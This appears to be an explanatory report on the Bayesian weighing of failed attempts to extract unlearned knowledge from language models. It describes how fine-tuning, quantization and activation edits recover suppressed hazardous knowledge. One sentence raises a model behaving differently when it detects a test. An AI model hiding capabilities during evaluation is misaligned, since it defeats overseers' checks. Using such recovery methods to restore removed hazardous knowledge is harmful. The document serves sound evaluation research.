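# Bayesian weighing of failed extraction attempts as evidence that a language model lacks knowledge

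## What does it mean for a language model to lack knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It learns many facts from training on trillions of words, and developers sometimes want to remove some of them, such as a private person's address, the contents of a copyrighted book, or technical detail that could help someone build a weapon. To check whether the removal worked, testers attack the model by trying various ways to make it reveal the material. A successful attack is fairly conclusive evidence that the knowledge remains, provided the attack did not itself supply the answer. If an attack fails, the knowledge may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak to find it. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much such failures should count.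 This requires first defining what it means for knowledge to be "gone".

### How weights hold facts

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and nothing in them resembles a list of sentences. Much of factual recall happens in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which multiply the model's internal state by large fixed matrices. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an overview of research on model internals, compares these matrices to the wiring of a switchboard because they connect one feature to another. For example, a state representing a book picks up features of its author.

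In an artificial setting, a model's storage of facts can be quite separate from its other abilities, though ordinary training doesn't separate them so neatly. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes small models with an MLP that stores which author wrote which book. Replacing it with an MLP that stored different pairings made the models only about 3% worse at predicting the words around the facts ("the", "author", "of").

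A model can also store only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of bits, which have no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 for published estimates. If the 3.6-bit figure carries over to a model with 8 billion parameters, its weights hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size whose training text took up around 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. So a model never stores much of its training text, even when no one tries to make it forget.

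### Unlearning, suppression and removal

A developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge can filter the relevant documents out of the training data before training starts. For an existing model, this means retraining from scratch. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) calls this impractical given the size of the datasets. The alternative is unlearning, further training meant to remove the target knowledge from the finished model.

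Researchers use "unlearning" for different aims. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. The goal of exact unlearning is a model equivalent to one that never saw the data. The goal of approximate unlearning is to limit the data's statistical influence, and the goal of heuristic unlearning is a model that refuses to produce the content. A method can fully achieve heuristic unlearning even if the model retains every fact.

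The rest of this report depends on the distinction between removal and suppression. Removal changes the weights so that they no longer encode the knowledge, while suppression stops the model from showing knowledge that its weights still encode. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a middle case in which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not wholly gone. It classes most gradient-based methods, which train the model away from the unwanted text, as suppression.

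Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) observed suppression directly in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught models facts about fictitious authors in five languages, applied unlearning, and then compared the models layer by layer. The early layers, which represent meaning in a form that the languages share, were largely unchanged. Most of the change was in later layers, near the point where the internal state becomes words. A single adjustment to the internal state while the model ran restored 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

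Deeb and Roger give removal an exact form. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the weights after the original training, and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949 and every document gave that date. If the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from the resulting weights which of the two worlds the model came from. The condition is clear and very strict: a statistical trace too faint for anyone to exploit would already violate it. Nor can anyone check it directly, since the second world is not available for training.

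### Two hypotheses and a working definition

The target knowledge is that founding year, the specific fact a model may lack. For a given model, the hypothesis *Present* is that its weights still encode the year, and *Absent* is that they do not. Both hypotheses concern only that model and that fact, so a model that lacks the year may well encode the address of the headquarters.

Work on memorization offers a more practical test of presence than mutual information. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, search for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given training text word for word, and count the text as memorized if that prompt is shorter than the text. The idea is that a short prompt cannot contain all of a longer text, so the rest must have come from the weights. In one demonstration, a Llama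 2 chat model declined to give famous quotations when instructed not to, but a handful of optimized tokens (word fragments) still made it produce a sixteen-word quotation.

This generalizes slightly to a working definition: a model has a piece of knowledge if some procedure can bring it out while supplying less information than the knowledge itself contains. The limit on supplied information is necessary because, as Morris and colleagues point out, a suitable input can make a language model produce almost any output, so the output alone doesn't show that the model had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues ask for the same limit under the name "minimal information injection".

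Counting words does not work for short facts, though. "In what year did the World Health Organization begin?" is longer than "1948", but it reveals nothing about the answer, because someone who didn't know the answer could have written it. The relevant measure is information about the answer, which Morris and colleagues quantify as compression, meaning how many fewer bits it takes to specify the answer with the model than without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tester knows only that the year is in the twentieth century. Specifying one year in a hundred takes about 6.6 bits. If the model gives 1948 a probability of one half, specifying the year takes 1 bit, so the model has contributed 5.6 bits. If it gives 1948 a probability of one tenth, it has contributed 3.3 bits.

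Knowledge comes in degrees, but the two hypotheses being compared are that the model has the knowledge or lacks it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as a fraction. It takes all pairs of a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and calculates the share in which a score taken from the model ranks the right answer higher. Anyone who needs a yes or no has to choose a cut-off, preferably before testing, and a different cut-off can change the conclusion about the same model from knowledge being present to its being absent.

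It is harder to decide whether a model lacks a fact when that fact follows from others. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the case of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) likewise reports that facts a model no longer recalls directly can often be recovered by several steps of reasoning over related knowledge, and proposes removing those supporting facts as well. The working definition counts the volcano fact as present if the model itself can infer it, since all the premises came from its weights. The case is less clear when an outside judge does the reasoning, as in Wei and colleagues' test, because some of the information may come from the judge. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by limiting their definition to answers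 that are practically impossible to guess. This works for dates and names but much less well for a skill or a mechanism, which a capable model might work out from ordinary textbook material.

Under this definition, one successful procedure is enough to show that a model has a piece of knowledge, but to say that the model lacks it is to claim that every procedure would fail, including those nobody has thought of yet.

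### The classes of attack

An extraction attempt, or attack, is any procedure meant to make a model reveal the target knowledge. The main types of attack change different things, so they require different access to the model.

Prompting attacks, also called input-space attacks, change only the model's input, for instance by rewording a question or adding a prefix found by a search algorithm. Anyone who can send the model text can try them, although the strongest search algorithms also use the model's weights.

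Xiang and colleagues altered the model's activations, the numbers that pass between layers while it runs. To do this, an attacker needs a copy of the model that they can run and modify.

Quantization rounds the weights to a lower precision, and people routinely use it to fit a model onto cheaper hardware. It requires little more than a copy of the weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) ranks it among the easiest attacks because it needs no access to the training pipeline, no crafted prompts and no further optimization.

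Fine-tuning resumes training on a small set of examples. It requires the weights, or a provider who lets customers fine-tune through an interface.

The last three classes are tampering attacks, because they change the model's weights or internal activations. Even rounding the weights can bring back knowledge, and *QUAIL* (2026) explains how. Rounding divides the range of possible weights into buckets and moves every weight in a bucket to the same value. In an example with invented numbers, the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8 and 4-bit rounding uses steps of 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.21 to 0.23, both values would round to 0.2 and the change would vanish. When this happens across a large share of the weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original. Unlearning that moves weights further can avoid this, and the method introduced in *Fast Unlearning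 at Scale* kept its low memorization scores at 4 bits on two benchmarks.

Tampering with a model can help evaluate it even when the worry is what users can get out by typing, because no search can cover every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst output that a prompt search finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst output the model can give.

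### Failing to answer and failing to store

Models fail to recall facts they have stored even when nobody has tried to hide anything. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the missing name and had it either continue the text or answer a question with the passage in view. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model may state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but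 could not recall directly. The researchers tried to exclude names that a reader could guess from the passages, which were typically about a hundred words long. Some guessable names may have remained, but the gap between storage and recall is wide.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether an answer was right. Scoring answers with the classifier revealed on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gain ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries.

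*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment that tracked facts from when a model was trained on them to when it appeared to lose them. The researchers invented twenty facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on them one after another. They ran the sequence with three random seeds and compared training that repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats with training that used 24 varied examples per fact. After the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for those trained on varied examples.

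The researchers also tracked the log-probability that the model assigned to one fixed statement of each fact. Writing ℓ for that value, the share of the original gain that survives is

(ℓ at the end − ℓ before writing) / (ℓ just after writing − ℓ before writing).

With invented values of −60 before writing, −10 just after and −25.5 at the end, the share of the gain that remains is 34.5/50, or 69%. O'Neill and colleagues found the same median share among the facts that looked most thoroughly forgotten, those for which the model failed every held-out question. Of the 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact written later. The newer fact had apparently interfered with the older one without overwriting all of it.

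The result rests on 54 cases, each pairing one fact with one seed, so it covers at most twenty distinct facts. All 54 come from the repeated-statement condition; only three cases in the other condition met the same standard of failure. O'Neill and colleagues say that they did not show the forgotten facts to be recoverable, and that their reading depends on a single statement per fact. A sentence can also stay more probable because its wording, such as an invented name, has become familiar, even if the model has not retained the claim. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trace remains after the model can no longer answer, but weaker evidence that the trace contains the fact.

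### Why nobody can simply look

We have to weigh failed extraction attempts because we can't check what a model knows by reading its weights. A model has no explicit list of the facts it holds, so when Wei and colleagues tried to map the facts surrounding a target, they had to take candidates from an outside database and test them one at a time. Classifiers like Gekhman and colleagues' use the activations that a particular question produces, so they may miss knowledge that the question doesn't activate. Deeb and Roger mention that such classifiers scored poorly on models treated with an unlearning method called RMU, even though hand-crafted prompts could still extract the knowledge.

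*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) tries to look more directly. It subtracts the model's internal state for an anonymized question from its state for the same question with the names left in. These differences point in similar directions when the model knows the subject and scatter when it doesn't. In ten models, this cleanly separated Harry Potter from fictitious authors. The signal was much weaker in models that had undergone unlearning. Its best rank correlation with how well examples in the prompt brought the knowledge back was about 0.5 in absolute value, and the sign of the correlation changed with the type of attack.

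The ideal reference would be a model trained from scratch on the same data minus the target. Peleg and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive and conclude that there is "no true oracle" for what a model's weights contain. Researchers can sometimes train such a model, however. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that keeps its knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a component that can be switched off, and compares it with a model retrained without the books. With the component off, the two matched in how well they predicted the books' text and on a second test of knowledge beyond verbatim recall. Even with a retrained model for comparison, the match is shown only on the measures the researchers chose.

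## When is a failed attempt evidence that the knowledge is gone?

How much a failed attack should count depends on how much more often the attack fails when the knowledge is absent than when it is present.

In an invented example, 1,000 models have undergone unlearning. The target knowledge is absent from 100 of them and present in the other 900. A tester runs the same attack on each model. It recovers the knowledge from half of the models that have it and never appears to succeed on a model that lacks it. The attack therefore fails on all 100 models without the knowledge and on 450 of those with it. Of these 550 models, 100 lack the knowledge, or about 18%. If the tester picks one of the 1,000 models at random, the probability that it lacks the knowledge is 10% before the attack and about 18% after the attack fails.

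### The rule in odds form

Bayes' theorem does this calculation for any numbers. It is simplest with odds, here the probability of absence divided by the probability of presence, so that a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The theorem states that

P(Absent | failure) = P(failure | Absent) × P(Absent) / P(failure),

where the vertical bar means "given". The same equation holds with Present in place of Absent. Dividing one by the other cancels P(failure) and leaves

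posterior odds of absence = prior odds of absence × *L*.

Here *L*, the likelihood ratio for absence, is P(failure | Absent) / P(failure | Present). Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the attack succeeds if the knowledge is present, and let *f* be the false-recovery probability, the chance that it appears to succeed although the knowledge is absent. The attack then fails with probability 1 − *f* in the one case and 1 − *d* in the other, so

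*L* = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*).

In the example, *f* is 0 and *d* is 0.5, so *L* is 2. The odds that the knowledge is gone rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 2/11, or 18%. The table gives the result of one failure for four attacks of different strength, all with *f* = 0 and an illustrative prior of 10%.

| Detection probability *d* | *L* for one failure | Odds of absence afterwards | Probability of absence afterwards |
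|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 to 9 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 to 9 | 52.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 to 9 | 91.7% |

If an attack would find the knowledge only one time in twenty, its failure barely changes the estimate. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies *L* by ten, because the attack then misses one time in a hundred instead of one in ten.

The rule can also be used to find the *L* needed to reach a target probability. A tester who starts out 10% confident that the knowledge is gone and wants to be 95% confident must move the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, which requires an *L* of 171. A single failed attack is enough only if the attack detects knowledge that is present with a probability of at least 0.994, missing it at most once in 171 tries. A tester who starts from even odds needs an *L* of 19, which requires a detection probability of about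 0.95.

Raising *f* from 0 to 0.1 lowers *L* by only a tenth, but *f* matters a great deal when it is close to *d*. If *d* = *f*, then *L* = 1 and a failure changes nothing, however often the attack succeeds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same ratio for red-teaming, the practice of testing AI systems by attacking them, and compares two procedures with invented success rates. Both succeed 90% of the time when the hypothesis under test is true. When it is false, the first succeeds 10% of the time and the second 85%. One failure changes the odds by a factor of 9 with the first procedure but only 1.5 with the second, for which even five independent failures change the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

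"Repeat after me" prompts are a real example of equal success rates. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an OLMo 2 model such prompts with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model reproduced both kinds at the same rate because it only had to copy them from the prompt. Success or failure at copying a passage is therefore not evidence about whether the model memorized it.

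### "Absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence"

This slogan, popular among scientists, seems to contradict the rule. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard used it in a dispute about ice sheets and credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence when he rejected the theory that the sea had once covered the land. He reasoned that a sea that high would have left traces in countless places, and hardly any had been found.

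The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the slogan is false if taken literally. He relied on the Law of Likelihood, which says that an observation favors whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) restates the core of the argument algebraically. If a find is more probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then the lack of a find must be less probable when the hypothesis is true, because the probabilities of finding and not finding add up to one. So whenever *d* is greater than *f* for an attack, *L* is greater than 1, and a failure is some evidence that the knowledge is absent. Sober's charitable reading of the slogan is that such evidence is often too weak to bother with, as in the first row of the table.

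The algebra also rules out treating a successful attack as proof that the knowledge is present and a failed one as a sign that it is well hidden, because the two outcomes can't both raise the probability that the model has the knowledge. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives an example of the same mistake. Earl Warren, then a senior Californian official, told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was an ominous sign, because it suggested that they were saving it for a coordinated strike. But actual sabotage would also have counted as evidence of a plot.

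In the first example, the attack succeeds on 45% of the models, which lowers their probability of absence to zero, and fails on the other 55%, which raises theirs to 18.2%. The weighted average is the 10% the tester started with, so if one result lowers the estimate, the other has to raise it. A failure also raises the probability that the knowledge, *if* it is present, sits where this attack can't reach it. That matters when choosing the next attack, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is present.

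### From the deletion procedure to the attack result

Sober's main example is about fossils. Two living species may share an ancestor or may have arisen separately. If they share one and evolution is gradual, organisms intermediate in form between them must have existed. If they arose separately, intermediates may have existed anyway; call the probability of that *q*. Let *a* be the probability that an expedition finds a fossil of an intermediate that did exist. The chance of a find is then *a* with common ancestry and *qa* with separate ancestry, and an expedition that comes back empty-handed favors separate ancestry by the ratio

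(1 − *qa*) / (1 − *a*).

The example is a chain with three links: a source (the ancestry), a trace that the source tends to leave (the intermediate organism), and an observation of the trace (the fossil find). Unlearning has the same structure. The source is whether the deletion procedure worked, the trace is the knowledge in the weights, and the observation is the result of the attack. If the procedure did not work, the knowledge is still there. If it did work, the knowledge may still be there because it follows from text that the developer kept, as with the model that could infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano from what it knew about the crater. The probability that the knowledge is there even though the procedure worked is *q*, and *d* takes the place of *a*.

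Suppose that *d* is 0.9, *q* is 0.3 and there are no false recoveries. One failure multiplies the odds that the knowledge is absent by 10, but it multiplies the odds that the procedure worked by only 0.73/0.1, or 7.3. A success proves that the knowledge is present, but it multiplies the odds that the procedure failed by only 1/*q*, about 3.3, because a procedure that worked would still leave the knowledge in place 30% of the time. An auditor checking what a model contains should therefore draw different conclusions from the same attack than a developer checking whether a method works.

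The formula assumes that an attack has the same chance, *d*, of recovering the knowledge however the knowledge survived. Strevens makes the same assumption about fossils and defends it as roughly true. It is less safe for language models. Step-by-step reasoning may recover a fact that the model can work out from retained text, but recovering a fact that unlearning suppressed directly may require altering the weights. In that case, *d* depends on whether the unlearning procedure worked.

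Failing to extract a book is poor evidence that a model never trained on it, because a model can train on a book without memorizing it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that many books in Books3, a collection used to train the Llama models, yielded no extractable text unique to them. A failed extraction may be better evidence that the weights don't encode the book, because training affects extraction only through what the weights encode.

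### Why one success can settle the matter

A success multiplies the odds of presence by *d*/*f*, and a failure multiplies the odds of absence by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). The two factors can differ greatly. The table uses invented numbers to compare two searches whose successes are equally informative.

| Chance of a find if the thing exists | Chance of an apparent find if it does not | Weight of a find | Weight of no find |
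|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.009 | 0.001 | 9 | 1.008 |

Both searches are nine times as likely to find something if the thing exists as if it doesn't. But the second search almost never finds anything in either case, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that the thing doesn't exist. Most people who repeat the slogan are presumably thinking of searches like the second.

If *f* is zero, a single success proves that the knowledge is present, however weak the attack was. If *f* is small but not zero, the weight of a success depends on the ratio of *d* to *f*. Kaur gives a reproduced success a weight of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the probability of a false positive. This is correct only if the procedure was certain to succeed on a model with the capability; otherwise the weight is *d*/*ε*. In the second row of the table, false finds occur only once in a thousand searches, but a find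 has a weight of 9 rather than 1,000 because true finds are nearly as rare. When an attack that was unlikely to work finally succeeds, researchers should therefore check how it produced the answer before treating the question as settled.

Cooper and colleagues measured rates for a similar comparison using passages from Wikipedia. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the beginning of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had not seen. At these rates, a match multiplies the odds that a passage was in the training data by about 4, while a mismatch multiplies the odds that it wasn't by only 1.06.

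A failure can, however, be stronger evidence than a success. Comparing the two ratios shows that, for an attack with *d* greater than *f*, this happens exactly when *d* + *f* is more than 1. An attack with a detection probability of 0.99 and a false-recovery probability of 0.2 (again invented numbers) gives a weight of about 5 to a success and 80 to a failure. An attack has this profile if it works on nearly every model that has the knowledge but sometimes supplies the answer to a model that lacks it.

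Kaur also describes tests in which a clean result outweighs a single harmful output, but these tests measure how often a model misbehaves, not whether it can. One example compares the hypotheses that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and to 0.5%. If a tester tries 520 prompts and sees no harmful answer, the result favors the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One harmful answer also favors the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because the tester would expect about five at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. But when the question is whether a model has a piece of knowledge at all, 519 failures don't outweigh one genuine recovery.

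### Do testers have to agree on the detection probability?

Strevens reads the slogan differently, to mean that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. By objective he means, roughly, that scientists agree on the probabilities involved. Everyone agrees that an expedition will find no fossil of an animal that never existed. But the chance of missing a fossil of one that did exist depends on where the animal lived, how its remains might have fossilized and where the expedition dug. Scientists who disagree about these assumptions will disagree about how much weight to give an expedition that finds nothing. Finding a fossil, however, settles the question whatever probability each scientist gave to finding one, because it would be impossible if the animal had never existed.

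The objection applies to language models almost unchanged. Suppose that unlearning may have suppressed a fact either shallowly, in which case an attack recovers it with probability 0.95, or deeply, in which case the probability is 0.1. (All the numbers here are illustrations.) One tester thinks that any suppression is shallow with probability 0.8, and another puts this at 0.3. Averaging over the two possibilities, the first tester expects the attack to recover a suppressed fact with probability 0.78, and the second with probability 0.355. If both start with a 10% probability that the fact is absent, the same failed attack raises it to 34% for the first and 15% for the second. Both count the failure as evidence of absence, but as Strevens says of the fossil hunters, that agreement isn't much use unless they also agree on how strong the evidence is.

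Strevens interprets the slogan without defending it, and he calls one consequence of his reading "rather extreme". On that reading, a fruitless search would never count as scientific evidence unless it had covered every possibility. Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so by this standard no amount of testing could support a claim that knowledge is gone. A milder response is to calculate *L* across the range of values that testers give *d*. If reasonable testers put *d* anywhere between 0.355 and 0.78, then *L* lies between 1.6 and 4.5, and testers at both ends of the range can accept that one failure of this attack doesn't make absence more likely than presence.

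Testers can estimate *d* by attacking a model known to have a piece of knowledge and recording how often the attack works. Fossil hunters can't run an equivalent test because they don't know how many fossils were there to find. Kaur calls for such a positive control and argues that a null result "cannot be weighed at all" without one. The control makes *d* much less a matter of opinion, but the tester still has to assume that the knowledge, if the target model has it, would be about as easy to extract as it was from the reference model. Kaur notes that this assumption could fail if the target model behaves differently when it detects a test, since its knowledge may then be harder to extract.

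### Searches that were never likely to succeed

On Sober's account, absence is strong evidence only when a find was likely. Brewer objects that geologists argue from absence about the very distant past, where they can't expect much to have survived. Brewer's example is the date when plate tectonics began. Geologists think certain rocks, such as blueschist, form only where one plate slides under another or pushes ocean crust onto land. Apart from a few doubtful older specimens, all known examples date from roughly the last billion years. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began no earlier than that. His critics reply that older examples may have eroded, or that a hotter Earth may not have produced blueschist at all.

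Brewer thinks geologists should still treat the absence as evidence, because doing so prompts them to investigate the assumptions behind it. Stern, for instance, had to argue that erosion did not destroy the missing rocks. He reasoned that erosion affects each rock type differently, so heavy losses would have broken the correlation between their frequencies over time, but geologists do observe that correlation.

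This is a good reason to investigate why a search found nothing, but not to believe more strongly that there was nothing to find. Brewer even says that scientists should act as if the hypothesis favored by the absence were true. Brewer is referring to further research, where a wrong guess wastes some time, but a developer who wrongly acts as if dangerous knowledge were gone may release a model that still has it.

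Brewer is right, though, that an absence becomes stronger evidence as researchers look for other explanations and fail to find them, and the formula can express this. Take the tester who put the probability of shallow suppression at 0.3. Suppose later research shows that this unlearning method never suppresses knowledge deeply, and this finding gives no reason to change the prior. The detection probability becomes 0.95 and *L* becomes 20. The tester's estimate of absence rises from 15% to 69% without another attack, because the tester has learned that the original attack was less likely to miss knowledge that was still there.

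### What the rule adds to "no guarantee"

In *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, a study of small image classifiers, Becker and Liebig (2022) wrote that a failed attack is "in no case a guarantee" that unlearning removed the information. The attacker may have chosen poor settings or the wrong kind of attack, and someone may later invent one that works. They concluded that a failed attack is a necessary but not sufficient sign of successful unlearning.

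A guarantee here means a posterior probability of 100%. From any prior below that, it requires an infinite *L*, and therefore an attack that never misses. No real attack meets that standard, so Becker and Liebig's warning is correct, but it applies equally to an attack that misses half the time and to one that misses once in a thousand. The formula treats a failure by the second as much stronger evidence. Poor settings or an unsuitable type of attack may lower *d*, and a tester can estimate by how much. But an attack that never properly ran, for instance because a fine-tuning job crashed, gives no result to weigh. Strevens likewise sets aside the expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the dig. Today's failures are evidence about attacks that don't exist yet only so far as they make it less likely that there is anything to find.

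The formula also implies that failed attacks are a necessary condition for successful unlearning only if *f*, the probability that an attack produces the answer from a model that lacks the knowledge, is zero. Otherwise, an attack can appear to succeed even after the knowledge has been removed.

Cooper and colleagues put the warning more strongly, writing that falling short of their test's threshold for claiming memorization is "*not* evidence against memorization". Read literally, this is too strong for any test that memorized passages pass more often than others, but it accurately describes what they measured. They set the threshold by scoring passages the model never saw, which limits *f*, and did not estimate how often the test misses memorized passages. With *f* capped at 1% and *d* unknown, the *L* for a failure could be barely more than 1 or several hundred, and only an estimate of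 *d* can narrow that down.

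## How likely is an attack to fail when the knowledge is still there?

An attack on a model that still has the knowledge fails with probability 1 − *d*. To estimate *d*, a tester needs models known to have the knowledge, and the usual proof that an unlearned model still has it is that another attack extracted it. Che and colleagues attacked 65 unlearned models in eleven ways, so their results show how often one kind of attack fails on models where another kind succeeds.

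### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

All 65 models began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers produced 64 of them by applying eight unlearning methods and saving the model at eight points during each. The inventors of one method had released the other model. The target knowledge was dual-use biology, which serves legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. The researchers measured it with the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. The original model's accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

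RMU, RepNoise and representation rerouting (RR) are similar methods that scramble or redirect the model's internal representations of the target text. RMU+LAT adds adversarial perturbations to RMU's training. GradDiff trains the model to predict the target text badly and other text well. ELM trains it to imitate a model that lacks knowledge of the subject, and PB&J alters the activations in whatever way most hurts performance on the target text. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it.

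Five of the attacks were input-space attacks, which added text to the prompt. Three used search algorithms to find the text, one had another language model propose it, and one used text a person wrote by hand. Of the six tampering attacks, two perturbed the model's activations, one deleted its least important weights, and three used different kinds of fine-tuning. Every attack had to find a single change that worked for all questions, so it couldn't raise accuracy by steering the model to the right letter on a particular question. The researchers also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but left both out because they consistently failed.

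The table gives the accuracy of the best model from each method. Che and colleagues chose these models using a score that rises when a model loses the target knowledge and falls when it loses other abilities. The last column gives results on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers, scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before any attack | After best input-space attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers |
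|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The attacks that worked also took less compute. The most compute-intensive prompt search ran the model up to 25,600 times. Che and colleagues say the fine-tuning attacks used 16 training steps or fewer, although their list of settings includes runs of 50. On six of the eight methods, one fine-tuning step on 64 passages raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The better of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input-space attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed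 a private input-space attack that most of the team could not access, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

### What one more failure is worth

An attack counts as a success here if it raises accuracy above 0.475, halfway between guessing and the original model's accuracy. Tampering then succeeds on seven of the eight models, all except TAR, so those seven have the knowledge. The best input-space attack succeeds on none of the seven, and its highest accuracy is 0.39, against RMU+LAT.

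Suppose a tester runs the same five input-space attacks on another unlearned model, and all of them fail. Zero successes in seven trials can't rule out an attack that works occasionally, so *d* may be above zero. A standard approach is to treat every value of *d* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, and then update on the seven failures. Under that assumption, the probability of seven failures in a row is the average of (1 − *d*)⁷ over all values of *d*, which is 1/8. The probability of eight in a row is 1/9. The probability of an eighth failure after seven is therefore (1/9)/(1/8), or 8/9.

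If the attacks never produce false recoveries, *L* is 1/(8/9), or about 1.13. Five failed attacks, some of which took thousands of runs of the model, therefore raise a prior of 10% to only 11%.

This *L* applies to all five attacks together, because the table reports only the best of them. The failure of a single attack would be even weaker evidence. The tester also could not multiply 1.13 by itself five times, because the input-space attacks tended to succeed and fail on the same models.

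The calculation depends on several choices, and the next table shows what happens when they change. All rows start from a prior of 10%.

| Assumption | Chance of another failure | *L* | Probability of absence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successes in 7 trials | 0.89 | 1.13 | 11.1% |
| No successes in 3 trials | 0.80 | 1.25 | 12.2% |
| Success means passing 0.35 (2 successes in 8 trials) | 0.70 | 1.43 | 13.7% |
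| *d* near the top of its plausible range, 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.45 | 13.9% |
| No data at all | 0.50 | 2.00 | 18.2% |

The second row allows for similarity among the methods. If four of them hide knowledge in much the same way, the seven models provide fewer than seven independent trials. The row uses three, which is an invented figure. The row also covers the possibility that some fine-tuning attacks taught the model the answers, in which case fewer than seven models are known to have had the knowledge.

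The third row lowers the threshold for success to 0.35, at which tampering succeeds on all eight models and input-space attacks succeed on two, RMU+LAT and ELM. But RMU+LAT scored 0.32 before the attack, so counting its score of 0.39 after the attack as a recovery is generous. The fourth row uses the value that *d* has a 5% chance of exceeding, given seven failures and the uniform starting assumption.

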